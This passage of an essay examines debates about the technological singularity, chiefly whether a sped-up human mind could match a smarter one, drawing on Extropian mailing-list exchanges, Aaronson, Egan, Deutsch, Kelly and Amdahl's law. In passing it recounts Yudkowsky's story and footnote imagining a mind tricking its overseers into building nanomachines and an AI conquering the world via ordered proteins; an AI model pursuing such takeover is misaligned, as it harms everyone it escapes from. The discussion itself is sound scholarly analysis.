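Participants often used the word "singularity" for different ideas. In 1998, Hanson complained that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Five days later, Vinge replied that his two claims left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson then gave up on the focused debate he had wanted, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans.

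Yudkowsky thought the word "singularity" had once had a definite meaning and had lost it. In December 1999 the columnist Michael Swaine wrote in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that it referred to the rushing pace of change and to graphs of processing power that shoot upwards. Yudkowsky objected in a letter, which the magazine printed in March 2000 and he reposted to a mailing list in July 2001. In his account, the word first referred to a mathematical function going to infinity, and then to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for a future containing beings more intelligent than the author trying to describe it. Others tried to calculate when this future would arrive by matching Moore's law to an estimate of the brain's processing power, and got 2035. Still others, Yudkowsky "half-seriously" among them,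 speculated that the curve really would go to infinity once AIs did the research.

After that, he wrote, any graph that went to infinity could pass for a Singularity. His example was world population, which had fitted a hyperbola better than an exponential curve, and the hyperbola reached infinity in 2029. But a larger population does not mean smarter minds, and population growth had in any case been slowing since the 1960s. The confusion made fast change seem more important than it was, since evidence of acceleration could look like evidence that superhuman minds were near.

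Yudkowsky credited Vinge with first using "Singularity" about the future, but von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress was decades older. People who used the word for fast change were therefore returning, probably without knowing it, to an older sense. Yudkowsky's complaint that they had confused two ideas was fair, but he was wrong about which idea came first.

Seven years later, Yudkowsky gave up trying to restore a single meaning and sorted the ideas into three schools. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

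| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
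| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter will use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly. |

Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the Accelerating Change school, Vinge in the Event Horizon school, and Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school. He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI claims to foresee what superhuman minds will do, which the Event Horizon school says is impossible. The same forecaster also assumes that those minds will make progress no faster than human engineers did. Yudkowsky called the usual mixture of the three schools "Singularity paste".

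The schools do not divide neatly into speed and quality. Accelerating Change deals with the speed of history and very little with the speed of individual minds. The Intelligence Explosion begins with smarter minds, but Yudkowsky's strong version gets part of its pace from hardware, since progress would run on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons. Hanson's uploads fit none of the three schools. They are humanlike and partly predictable, and their great advantage is that there can be so many of them.

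### Did their professions decide it?

Yudkowsky had offered an explanation for the disagreement during the debate itself. On 18 September 1998 he sent the list a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Vinge, a mathematician, sees something self-referential and therefore unknowable. Drexler works on scales of nanoseconds and picoseconds, so he speaks of high-speed intelligence. Hanson, an economist, sees a revolution that will be rapid but knowable, like all the others. Yudkowsky, who gives his own profession as "cognitive engineer", loves intelligence and exalts the Singularity above everything else.

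The explanation works well for Drexler. His factor of a million came directly from comparing the physical parts of brains and machines, a natural comparison for a designer of molecular machinery. Kurzweil does not appear in the parody, but he could have been included. In the prologue to his 2005 book, he recalls noticing as a teenager in the 1960s that IBM released new machines every year, each cheaper and more powerful than the last. In 1968 he watched a computer match students to colleges in ten seconds, 3,600 times faster than the ten hours it took people. Yet he titled that prologue "The Power of Ideas" and says his boyhood reading taught him that the right idea can overcome any difficulty, a belief that could as easily have led him to advocate better thinking.

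Hanson fits less well. His economics explains what he thought uploads would do to wages, but not why he expected uploads. The premise of his 1994 essay, that AI is very hard to design, is not an economic claim. In a footnote he calls it his impression from nine years of AI research. The moderator who introduced him at a later talk said he had done that work at Lockheed and NASA, along with research on statistics and hypertext.

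The parody is also wrong about Vinge, as Yudkowsky's own letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* shows. The letter quotes Vinge's account of how the idea came to him. He had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Vinge was writing a story at the time and could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself, which is a novelist's problem more than a mathematician's. The parody has a separate verse for science-fiction authors, but in it they worry about inadequate funding and infrastructure.

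Yudkowsky already thought intelligence was what mattered before he became a "cognitive engineer", and he chose the work for that reason. He wrote in 1998 that when he read Vinge's novella *True Names* he learned how he would spend the rest of his life. More is also an awkward case, because he was a philosopher whose objections to a sudden Singularity were largely economic. He offered a version of the parody's theory, remarking that the idea of superintelligence transforming the world overnight comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist.

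Nor did everyone place "confidence in their own field above all others", as another verse has it. About two hours before he sent the parody, Yudkowsky had told the list that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler for the assurance that very fast computers were possible. (He did add that programming them seemed more probable to him than nanotechnology.)

What each man wanted to predict explains his emphasis on speed or quality better than his profession does. A fast human mind is still a human mind, so Hanson could work out its wages and Drexler its output, and Kurzweil could put dates on a curve without describing what a better mind would think. Vinge held that the arrival of better minds would make such forecasts fail. Yudkowsky was willing to say how soon the Singularity would come, but he answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with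 "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects the question.

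## Is there any thinking that speed cannot reach?

Vinge and Bostrom each used a sped-up dog to suggest that some thoughts lie beyond the reach of speed. Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. No speedup, however large, would give a dog human insight.
2. Some possible mind stands to humans as humans stand to dogs.
3. So no speedup, however large, would give a human that mind's insights.

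Hardly anybody disputes the premise about dogs, so the argument depends on the premise about humans. That premise is easy to accept for the wrong reason, which is that some possible mind may well exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds a dog's. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he saw no reason to think the human brain is the limit of what physics allows, since mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal have held it back. But the argument needs a gap that no amount of time could close, and a wide gap might only mean that humans would take longer to reach the same results.

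In October 1997 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, told the Extropians that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but does not make its solutions better. His example was an uploaded dog, which would still be a dog after living for millennia. This is only one example, and the dog may be limited by something that does not limit people.

Hal Finney had a similar doubt about insects, which some futurists used in place of dogs. In a September 1998 email exchange with colleagues, he pointed out that insects probably have no understanding at all, as we use the word. If so, their failure to understand people is weak evidence of how creatures that do understand things would fare with a greater mind. Finney tried to repair the comparison by asking how well an insect's built-in model of the world lets it cope with people. He thought it worked rather well, since butterflies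 avoid us, and lice and cockroaches thrive alongside us. People might likewise predict some of what posthumans do without grasping the thoughts behind it.

### A ceiling for machines

Computer science has a clear example of a gap that speed cannot close, and a higher level at which such gaps stop. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to write anything down. It can tell whether a line of text has an even number of letters, but it cannot tell, for lines of every length, whether each opening bracket has a matching closing one, because it would have to count the open brackets and would eventually run out of states. Making it faster does not help. A Turing machine, which has an endless tape to write on, can do this easily.

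One might expect some further machine to be as far beyond the Turing machine as the Turing machine is beyond the automaton. In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson replied that this intuition is mistaken. Past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some take longer about it. This property, universality, comes from a machine's ability to read a description of another machine as data and then follow the description step by step. (Mathematicians have defined more powerful machines on paper, but nobody knows how to build one.)

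Aaronson thought the same held for minds. He could accept much of what Kurzweil predicted as possible, if not soon, but he had "real trouble" with the idea that we would understand future AIs no better than dogs understand us. A human who thought ten thousand times faster would be "a pretty impressive fellow", but the rest of us could still understand what he did by playing it back in extreme slow motion.

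On this view the dog is below the threshold and we are above it, so no mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's. The reply needs a reason to put people above the threshold, and the long-lived human with scrap paper in Bostrom's FAQ seems to provide one. She follows a table of rules with entries such as "if you are on line 12 and the square reads 1, erase it, move one square to the left and go to line 40". With the right table, she can carry out any program, including one that amounts to a superintelligence, without needing to know what the calculation is about.

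### Twenty poodles

The trouble arises because she doesn't need any idea, as an earlier version of the argument shows. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians whether a human brain or a dog's would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. He thought the human's could if she ran an appropriate program, and guessed that a "universal intelligence algorithm" might even be simple enough for her to memorize. He then described how to do the same with dogs.

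Bostrom imagined a trainer spending a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. The dogs are then uploaded to a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical planet-sized computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape and carry out the simple instructions written beside it. A single dog would get bored and make mistakes, so the majority answer counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. Together, the poodles form a machine that runs the universal intelligence algorithm or simulates the brain of a human genius.

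Bostrom called the whole message "rather silly" the next day, but its joke about poodles seriously weakens the scrap-paper argument. If any creature that can carry out the steps of a program is above the threshold, then well-trained poodles are above it too, and the threshold no longer separates people from dogs. In the FAQ, he kept the example of the person with the scrap paper but omitted the poodles.

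The first replies came within hours. Finney wrote that fast humans or dogs could create a superintelligence in this way but would not be one. Yudkowsky wrote that it does not matter who carries out the operations, because any intelligence lies in the program. He said Bostrom was wrong "for much the same reason as Searle".

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself shut in a room with an English rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. His answers pass for a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. Many critics replied that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. Yudkowsky complained that Searle and Bostrom had both looked for the intelligence in whoever was carrying out the steps.

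Searle and his critics agree that the man in the Chinese room does not learn Chinese by following the rules, so the scrap-paper argument does not depend on which side is right. If he learns no Chinese, then a person who works through a superintelligence's program by hand does not gain its insights either. Bostrom accepted that only the whole system would be superintelligent. So even if a human can compute whatever a greater mind computes, it does not follow that she can understand it.

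Finney also thought the example left out the interesting question, which was how hard such a program is to write, since anybody who had it could run it far better on a computer. He asked instead about a person whom a genie had sped up a millionfold and who had only his own reasoning to apply. Bostrom answered that this person would be a superintelligence if he was sufficiently motivated and somebody had taught him a universal intelligence algorithm. (He set aside the loss of normal sensory contact, which he thought would probably drive the person mad within a second.) He suggested that anyone who knew the basics of programming could learn in less than a week how to make an arbitrarily powerful computer superintelligent. One might, for example, simulate evolution from the early Earth onwards. A working algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and nobody had discovered it because it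 would be far too inefficient to use.

Damien Sullivan replied that people already had a method, which was to do a bunch of things, pick what worked best, and repeat. Bostrom answered that his own proposal had a gap, because the program would need some way to tell which of the networks it bred were intelligent. Checking them by hand would take too long, and a fixed IQ test would breed networks that could answer only those particular questions. The fast thinker would therefore need a good criterion of intelligence before his speed was of much use to him, and speed alone would not give him one. If he did find one, he would have built a greater mind, but his own would be unchanged.

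### Egan's notebook

The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan thought humans have crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing" with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. Trained poodles, in his view, cannot reach it. He said this in a 2008 interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted part of it as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford had asked about the blows that science since Copernicus has dealt to human self-importance, and Egan thought the threshold set a limit to that process.

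If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that something broadly similar is true of minds and what they can understand. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but with enough patience "and a very large notebook" we could understand all of it.

Egan called this a suspicion, and the theorem about computers does not prove it, because the theorem concerns calculation. He gave it some support elsewhere in the interview, which appears in Blackford's *Aurealis interview 2009* (2010). Scientists and mathematicians who work with "advanced" concepts, he said, are mostly performing fairly simple manipulations of ideas that are unfamiliar to other people. Plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics in which Einstein wrote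 general relativity. If every hard idea breaks down into easy steps like these, patience is enough to learn it.

Patience may not be enough to invent a theory, though. Mathematicians had tensor calculus by 1900, but Einstein did not complete general relativity until 1915. In Egan's example, the aliens have already made the discoveries and are willing to explain them. A human mind might be able to follow everything they explain and still be unable to discover most of it on its own.

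One of Blackford's readers reached the same conclusion by a different argument, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had attacked the idea that two groups of thinkers could have conceptual schemes so different that neither could translate the other's. The reader inferred that if the aliens think at all, we can eventually translate their thoughts. But Davidson's argument is about what could count as evidence that something is a language. It does not rule out thoughts that we would not recognize as thoughts, as a dog presumably does not recognize algebra.

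### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, developed the suspicion into a doctrine in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anybody can explain. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he believes human minds have reached a sort of escape velocity, meaning that nothing in the universe is beyond their understanding and no categorical difference separates people from aliens or a superintelligent AI.

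Deutsch's reason is that the world can be explained. If there were beings who are to us as we are to animals, we could never explain some of what happens, and he regards belief in such beings as belief in the supernatural. But a thing can have a natural explanation that a particular kind of mind cannot grasp, as is already the case for dogs. Deutsch can fairly answer that dogs do not explain anything, so their limits are not evidence about creatures that do. This answer still does not establish that a creature able to explain some things can explain everything.

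*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short critique of Deutsch, makes a more practical objection. All universal computers are equal in theory, but real ones have limited memory and speed, and nobody would call them equally capable. Deutsch's defence is that technology could augment people. That may save his claim about what humanity can eventually understand, but it does not help the case for speed, because a person with added memory is no longer just a faster human.

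Deutsch does not think that a good enough brain guarantees progress, either. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that for most of our species' history our ancestors "were barely people", and not because their brains were inadequate. If he is right, speeding up one of those early communities a thousandfold might have produced little except many more generations living as their grandparents had.

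### Does a notebook make up for a small mind?

Another of Blackford's readers, Harald Striepe, objected that conscious understanding requires a person to model many things at once. That takes working memory, the small store of items a person can keep in mind together. Paper makes up completely for limited working memory in long multiplication, because each step involves only a few digits. It helps less when the insight is seeing how things on different pages fit together.

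Suppose a detective has a thousand clues in a notebook, and four of them together identify the murderer. Someone who could hold all thousand in mind might just see the answer. The detective can hold only four at a time, so she has to search for the right four, and there are about 41 billion ways to choose them. At one choice a second, trying them all would take some 1,300 years. A thousandfold speedup would reduce that to sixteen months. If the solution depends on all thousand clues at once, however, she has to find a way to group them until the whole fits in her head, as a reader groups letters into words. People are good at this, but nobody knows whether every structure that a larger mind could hold can be grouped this way.

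Written notes are less help with boredom. Bostrom needed twenty poodles because one would lose interest, and he simply stipulates that the human in his FAQ makes no mistakes. A real person could catch most of her errors by doing everything twice, but a notebook would not keep her interested in a problem for a thousand years or help her recognize when to try something else.

Memory and patience also vary between people, so some people might be above the threshold and others below it. Finney argued in June 1996 that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard he thought. He proposed testing this by giving an average man some hard problems from the Mensa tests and unlimited time, though it might be difficult to stop him cheating. If Finney was right, Egan's "we" does not include everybody. Deutsch would reject that conclusion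 because he thinks people differ in what they have learned, not in what they can understand.

A reader of Blackford's who signed himself D thought universality was rather beside the point. He granted that Einstein could explain his ideas to other people, at least those who "aren't too stupid", and that everyone involved may be a Turing machine. But the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware, and so would be expected to score about ten points out of every eleven against it. Since that hardware is universal for both programs, Rybka's advantage must come from something else.

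A fourth reader, wsinda, remarked that earthworms also have neurons, so by Egan's argument they should be able to understand us. This is unfair to Egan, because having neurons does not make a worm a universal thinker, any more than having a transistor makes a doorbell a computer. But it is reasonable to ask what makes a thinker universal. Egan's answer is abstract reasoning and Deutsch's is the ability to create explanations, but neither has a test as exact as the one that separates universal machines from other machines.

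It would also be a suspicious coincidence if humans had just crossed the last threshold. Part of the coincidence is easy to explain. The first species clever enough to build a civilization will probably build one soon after it becomes able to, so we should expect to be only a little above the level required. That is a good reason to think we are near the threshold for civilization, but no reason to think that threshold is the last.

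### Missing the point a hundred times faster

Even if humans can understand anything once they have the right concepts, they might never get those concepts. The Extropians argued about this in January 1997. Burkhead (1997), in *Intelligence increase (dynamic ontology)*, began by observing that everybody has an ontology, a mostly unspoken theory of what kinds of things there are. It comes partly from the wiring of our brains, which makes us see objects with boundaries, and partly from the first language we learn.

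Lyle Burkhead thought that science advances when people like Newton and Michael Faraday refine their ontology, that individuals become more intelligent by doing the same, and that speed has very little to do with it. If you speed somebody up and leave his ontology alone, Burkhead wrote, "he will just miss the point a hundred times faster". In his example, a child thinks of the moon as a thing up in the sky. But the moon raises tides on Earth, and Faraday thought of a body's gravitation as part of the body. On that view the moon is here as well as in the sky, and the bright disc is only its centre.

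Two hours later Dan Fabulich answered that someone who thinks faster over the same amount of time will think more, and that this is surely how a mind develops. Later that day Yudkowsky replied more fully that uploading would give people millions of years to alter themselves and upgrade their ontologies. He pointed out that no human philosopher had ever spent a million years thinking about anything, and said that we might miss the point the first ten times but would eventually get it. He thought a few trillion years would probably be enough for a normal human to work out "most of the Secrets of The Universe".

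Burkhead could accept the first reply entirely, because an upload who uses her time to alter her own mind ends up with a better mind. Only the second reply, about the normal human with trillions of years, contradicts him. That reply is a striking concession from someone who put intelligence first, although Yudkowsky hedged it with "probably" and "most". A month earlier, Yudkowsky had written that what human brains could do in billions of years was practically irrelevant, and nothing he told Burkhead retracts that.

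Burkhead's own examples count somewhat against him. Newton and Faraday had ordinary human brains, wired to see objects with boundaries, and they changed their ontology anyway. More time to think would presumably have let them change it further. But the change from Newton to Faraday took more than a century and many different people, most of whom learned the subject young and had no old theory to give up. One mind running very fast could do a century's thinking, but it would have no new students to start without the old theory. It could fail to see what needed to change for a long time, and its mistakes would have longer to become habits.

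### A few trillion years

Aaronson later conjectured that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if somebody slowed it down by a factor of *k*. He added that *k* might be something like 10²⁰. At that factor, a human would need about three trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thinking, which is more than two hundred times the age of the universe. This happens to be about as long as Yudkowsky gave his normal human to work out the secrets of the universe.

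Simulating even a much smaller mind by hand would be hopeless. The FAQ's higher estimate for the brain is 10¹⁷ instructions a second. By that estimate, a person who carried out one instruction a second on paper would take about three billion years to reproduce one second of another person's thinking.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues at length against treating such figures as a merely practical problem. He holds that how efficiently something can be computed often matters to philosophy as much as whether it can be computed at all. One of his topics is the problem of logical omniscience. In the usual formal models of knowledge, anybody who knows some axioms also knows everything that follows from them, so a child who has just learned the rules of chess would already know the best first move, which she does not. The claim that humans can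 already understand whatever a greater mind understands, given time, credits them with knowledge in much the same way.

A weaker form of the dog argument still holds, limited to speedups that somebody could build. No such speedup would give a dog human insight, and some possible mind may be so far beyond us that no such speedup would give us its insights either. Universality does not rule this out, because the gap only has to be too large for a buildable speedup to close.

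Anyone defending the original conclusion, that no speedup would be enough, has to show that there is some insight a human could never understand, even with endless time, paper and patience. They cannot show this by presenting the insight, because if they could explain it to us, we could understand it. A proof that people can check and understand does not qualify, even if none of them could have found it. The argument has to be indirect, and might start from people who can follow every rule in a subject and still never learn it.

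Anyone who holds that speed is enough has to show that understanding is universal, as calculation is, and that humans are above the threshold for it. For faster minds to keep up with better ones in practice, the slowdown factor *k* must also be small. If *k* is 10²⁰, Aaronson's figure, a human running a million times faster would still be a hundred trillion times too slow.

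## How much could speed alone achieve?

Suppose for now that somebody could build a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, the factor Drexler and Vinge both imagined. It would live through a year in about 31 seconds of outside time. It would have 114 years to think in an hour, more than 2,700 in a day, and some 19,000 in a week, which is longer than people have been farming.

The speedup also makes every wait longer for the fast mind. If a colleague takes ten minutes to answer a question, the fast mind waits nineteen years. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, writes that signals travel through optical fibre at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. At that rate a message from New York to London and back takes at least a twentieth of a second, or fifteen hours for the fast mind. Sandberg adds that a fast sensor receives less light for each reading.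 A camera that took a million times as many pictures a second would catch a millionth of the light in each.

How much a speedup helps depends on how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows. Suppose somebody has to find out which parcels in a pile add up to exactly one tonne, and knows no better method than checking every combination. Each added parcel doubles the number of combinations. At one combination a second, a pile of 24 parcels takes up to six and a half months. The same person running a million times faster could deal with 44 in only slightly more time. The speedup adds twenty parcels because twenty doublings make about a million (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). A further millionfold speedup would add another twenty.

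Speed helps more when the work grows more slowly with the size of the problem. The work of solving simultaneous equations by the standard method grows with the cube of their number. A hundred times as many equations take a million times as much work, so a mind a million times faster than an ordinary person's can solve 1,000 equations in the time that person needs for ten.

A better method can save as much time as a very large speedup. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of N samples, the obvious method takes about N² steps and the fast one about N log N. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer, and the ratio grows with the length of the signal. A fast mind might use some of its centuries to find such a method, but a mind that already had it would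 need far less speed to do the same work.

### Twenty doublings of chess

In January 2018 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, published a graph of chess programs' strength since the 1980s on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten assumed that computing power doubled every eighteen months, which amounts to twenty doublings in thirty years, or about a millionfold increase. Faster hardware must account for only part of the gain in ratings, since the algorithms were improving too.

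The number of legal moves explains much of this. A typical position has about thirty-five, so looking one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately, multiplies the positions to examine by about thirty-five. A program that examined every position would see fewer than four moves further ahead with a millionfold speedup. Good programs see further by skipping most positions, but each additional move ahead still multiplies the computing they need.

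In a follow-up post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten reported that some readers took linear gains in Elo to be exponential gains in quality. There is something in this. A player 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, a player 800 points ahead should score a hundred, and a player 1,200 points ahead a thousand. The rating goes up in equal steps while the ratio multiplies by ten. (Other readers brought up AlphaZero, a new program from DeepMind that had taught itself the game and was missing from the graph. Its strength came from a new way of learning as well as from a great deal of hardware.)

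Hutter had already shown how much can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that chess skill runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play. If we replace every score I with 1/(1 − I), a program's score grows without limit as it approaches perfect play, though its moves are the same. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible. Hanson's complaint about measuring quality raises the same problem. The chess graph doesn't resolve it, but does show that each equal step in rating took another round of doublings.

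In simpler games, speed eventually stops helping altogether. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and a player who knows it can't play any better by thinking faster. Nobody has found a perfect strategy for chess, let alone for science, so it is hard to say how much improvement is still possible in either. Felten thought it very plausible that designing better machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but he granted that nobody can know for sure.

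### Waiting for the cell

Scientists, unlike chess players, have to wait for experiments. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this his main argument against a sudden Singularity. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He found that belief in a Singularity Institute essay's remark that even humans could probably solve certain difficulties given hundreds of years to think about them.

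Kelly accepted that a smarter-than-human AI might well exist by 2045, but he denied that much would happen the next day. He argued that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain enough data. The missing data has to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run at any speed, but somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells, and that would take as long as the processes in those cells take.

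Kelly's physicists are smarter, not faster, so his objection applies to greater intelligence as well as to speed. It is also narrower than his mocking tone suggests, because he expected a super AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would.

Computer designers have a formula for this kind of limit. Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

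overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thought and one year of experiments. Thinking ten times faster would make the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster would make it 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast thought would make it only ten times faster, because the experiments would still take a year. A scientist thinking a million times faster would wait a million subjective years for them to finish.

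Fields differ greatly in how much of their work is thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because little except the speed of thought holds mathematicians back. He put particle physics and the parts of astronomy that depend on expensive space telescopes at the other. Doubling the speed of every astronomer, he wrote, would probably just leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time as at present".

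He also proposed a way to tell these kinds of field apart. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope and would never shut it down overnight. Most laboratories do close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, and Yudkowsky inferred that most research is limited more by people than by instruments. That doesn't quite follow, because a biologist's cultures keep growing overnight, and a laboratory may be short of staff and money rather than thought. But the comparison does suggest that Kelly chose his examples from fields where experiments are slow.

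### More thought per experiment

Amdahl's law treats the experimental part of the job as fixed, which Kelly's critics mostly denied. A scientist who thinks longer about each result may need fewer experiments. Johannes Kepler spent years on Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars before he found that the planet moves in an ellipse. If he had thought faster, he could have found this sooner without new measurements.

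Yudkowsky had made the general case a few months before Kelly's essay, in a short story called *That Alien Message*. Stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one each second, and over a month and a half they spell out a picture of about four million bits. The next picture comes ten years later. By then physicists have inferred from the first that it may show objects in five-dimensional space, and they soon have equations for how the objects move. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent aliens who are running our universe on a computer. Humanity persuades them to give it access to their internet, learns more from a handful of their physics papers than they had, and tricks an alien into mixing the ingredients of its first nanomachines. This takes three alien days from the first real conversation, which is half a billion years for humanity.

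Half a billion years in three days is a speedup of about sixty billion. With a millionfold speedup, humanity would have had only about 8,200 years. The people in the story also have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, so they are smarter than us as well as faster. And because the story is fiction, the author can make sure the pictures contain enough clues.

The story's argument about evidence does not depend on the plot, though. A single bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. In the ideal case, then, thirty bits are enough to pick one theory out of a billion, and scientists use vastly more than that. Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein was far from using his evidence efficiently. Thought could therefore replace a lot of experiment, but the argument doesn't show how much a fast human mind could replace. Hutter considered an agent that speeds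 up while its surroundings stay the same. It has more time to reflect on each observation and so should make better decisions, but he suspected there is a limit to what reflection can do with little information.

*Think Twice* (2013), a point-by-point reply to Kelly, listed four ways to speed up the experiments themselves. Researchers could run them faster, more efficiently or in parallel, or they could choose more useful ones. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If so, the year of experiments in the ten-year project would shrink to less than four days, and the limit on speeding up the whole project would rise from tenfold to a thousandfold. But the essay gives no example of anyone doing this, and running experiments in parallel only works when none of them depends on another's result. A test of whether a drug lets people live to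 130 would take decades even with a million participants.

The historical examples in *Think Twice* support greater intelligence more than speed. *Think Twice* says that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and people took most of that time to develop them into useful microscopes. The argument is that the right genius could have put the pieces together much earlier. But these societies had centuries and millions of people, and nobody did. A Roman who thought a million times faster might have thought of the balloon quickly, or might just have had ordinary Roman ideas faster.

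By 2013 Yudkowsky took the problem of slow experiments more seriously than he had in his story. He accepted that fast minds might spend much of their subjective time waiting for sensors and robot hands, which improve more slowly than computers do. But he preferred to picture such a mind as a fast human civilization in a box with a slow internet connection, with everybody working to get faster hands, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. In a footnote he imagined such an intelligence complaining that, although it took only four days to conquer the world from our perspective, it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive in the post.

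The proteins in the joke come from a scenario that Kelly had quoted with disbelief, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders some from a laboratory and uses them to build nanotechnology. The first step came in 2020, when DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. DeepMind had trained it on structures that laboratories had worked out through some fifty years of slow experiments. Nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky expected did not follow in the next few years, although he had supposed that a superhuman mind would design it.

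### Steps that have to wait their turn

A million ordinary people do as many hours of thinking as one person at a million times normal speed, but Sandberg explains that they can match that person only when the work can be split among them. To add up 1,024 numbers, one person needs 1,023 additions in a row. If 512 people each add one pair, then 256 of them add pairs of the results, and so on, the group finishes in ten rounds. Other calculations cannot be split like this. To find where three stars that pull on one another will be next year, one generally has to work out where they will be tomorrow, and then the day after.

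Yudkowsky thought that science and technology are largely of the second kind. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could invent the transistor without having heard of electricity. He called the number of steps that must happen in sequence "serial causal depth". Suppose a theory needs a thousand discoveries, each of which takes a month of thought and builds on the one before. However many ordinary people work on it, they will need at least 83 years. A single mind thinking a million times faster would need 44 minutes, if it could make the discoveries at all.

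The brain has especially little of such depth. Its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognizing a face, can take only about a hundred steps in a row, however many billions of neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky estimated that a single processor performs about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds, continued without pause for the last 150,000 years, would contain only about 10¹² remarks. He acknowledged that a remark can contain much more than one processor step, so the comparison shows how much depth computers have, not how much thinking they do.

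Yudkowsky drew his evidence about large groups from chess. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people. Young chess stars advised the team, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and he conceded that this weakened the example substantially. Kasparov was also a much better player than his opponents, not a faster one, so the game is better evidence of the limits of large groups than of the value of speed.

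Yudkowsky's impression was that science in general gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Far more people worked in science between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he did not think they had brought about more change. He admitted that he knew most fields only from a distance. If he was right, Hanson's cheap copies of workers would help science less than contract law, and a few very fast minds could make advances that a crowd of copies could not. But he also gave other possible explanations for why more scientists had not brought more change, including Max Planck's remark that a new theory wins only when its opponents die. Faster thinking would not remove that delay unless it also made people change their minds sooner.

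### Clinical trials and committees

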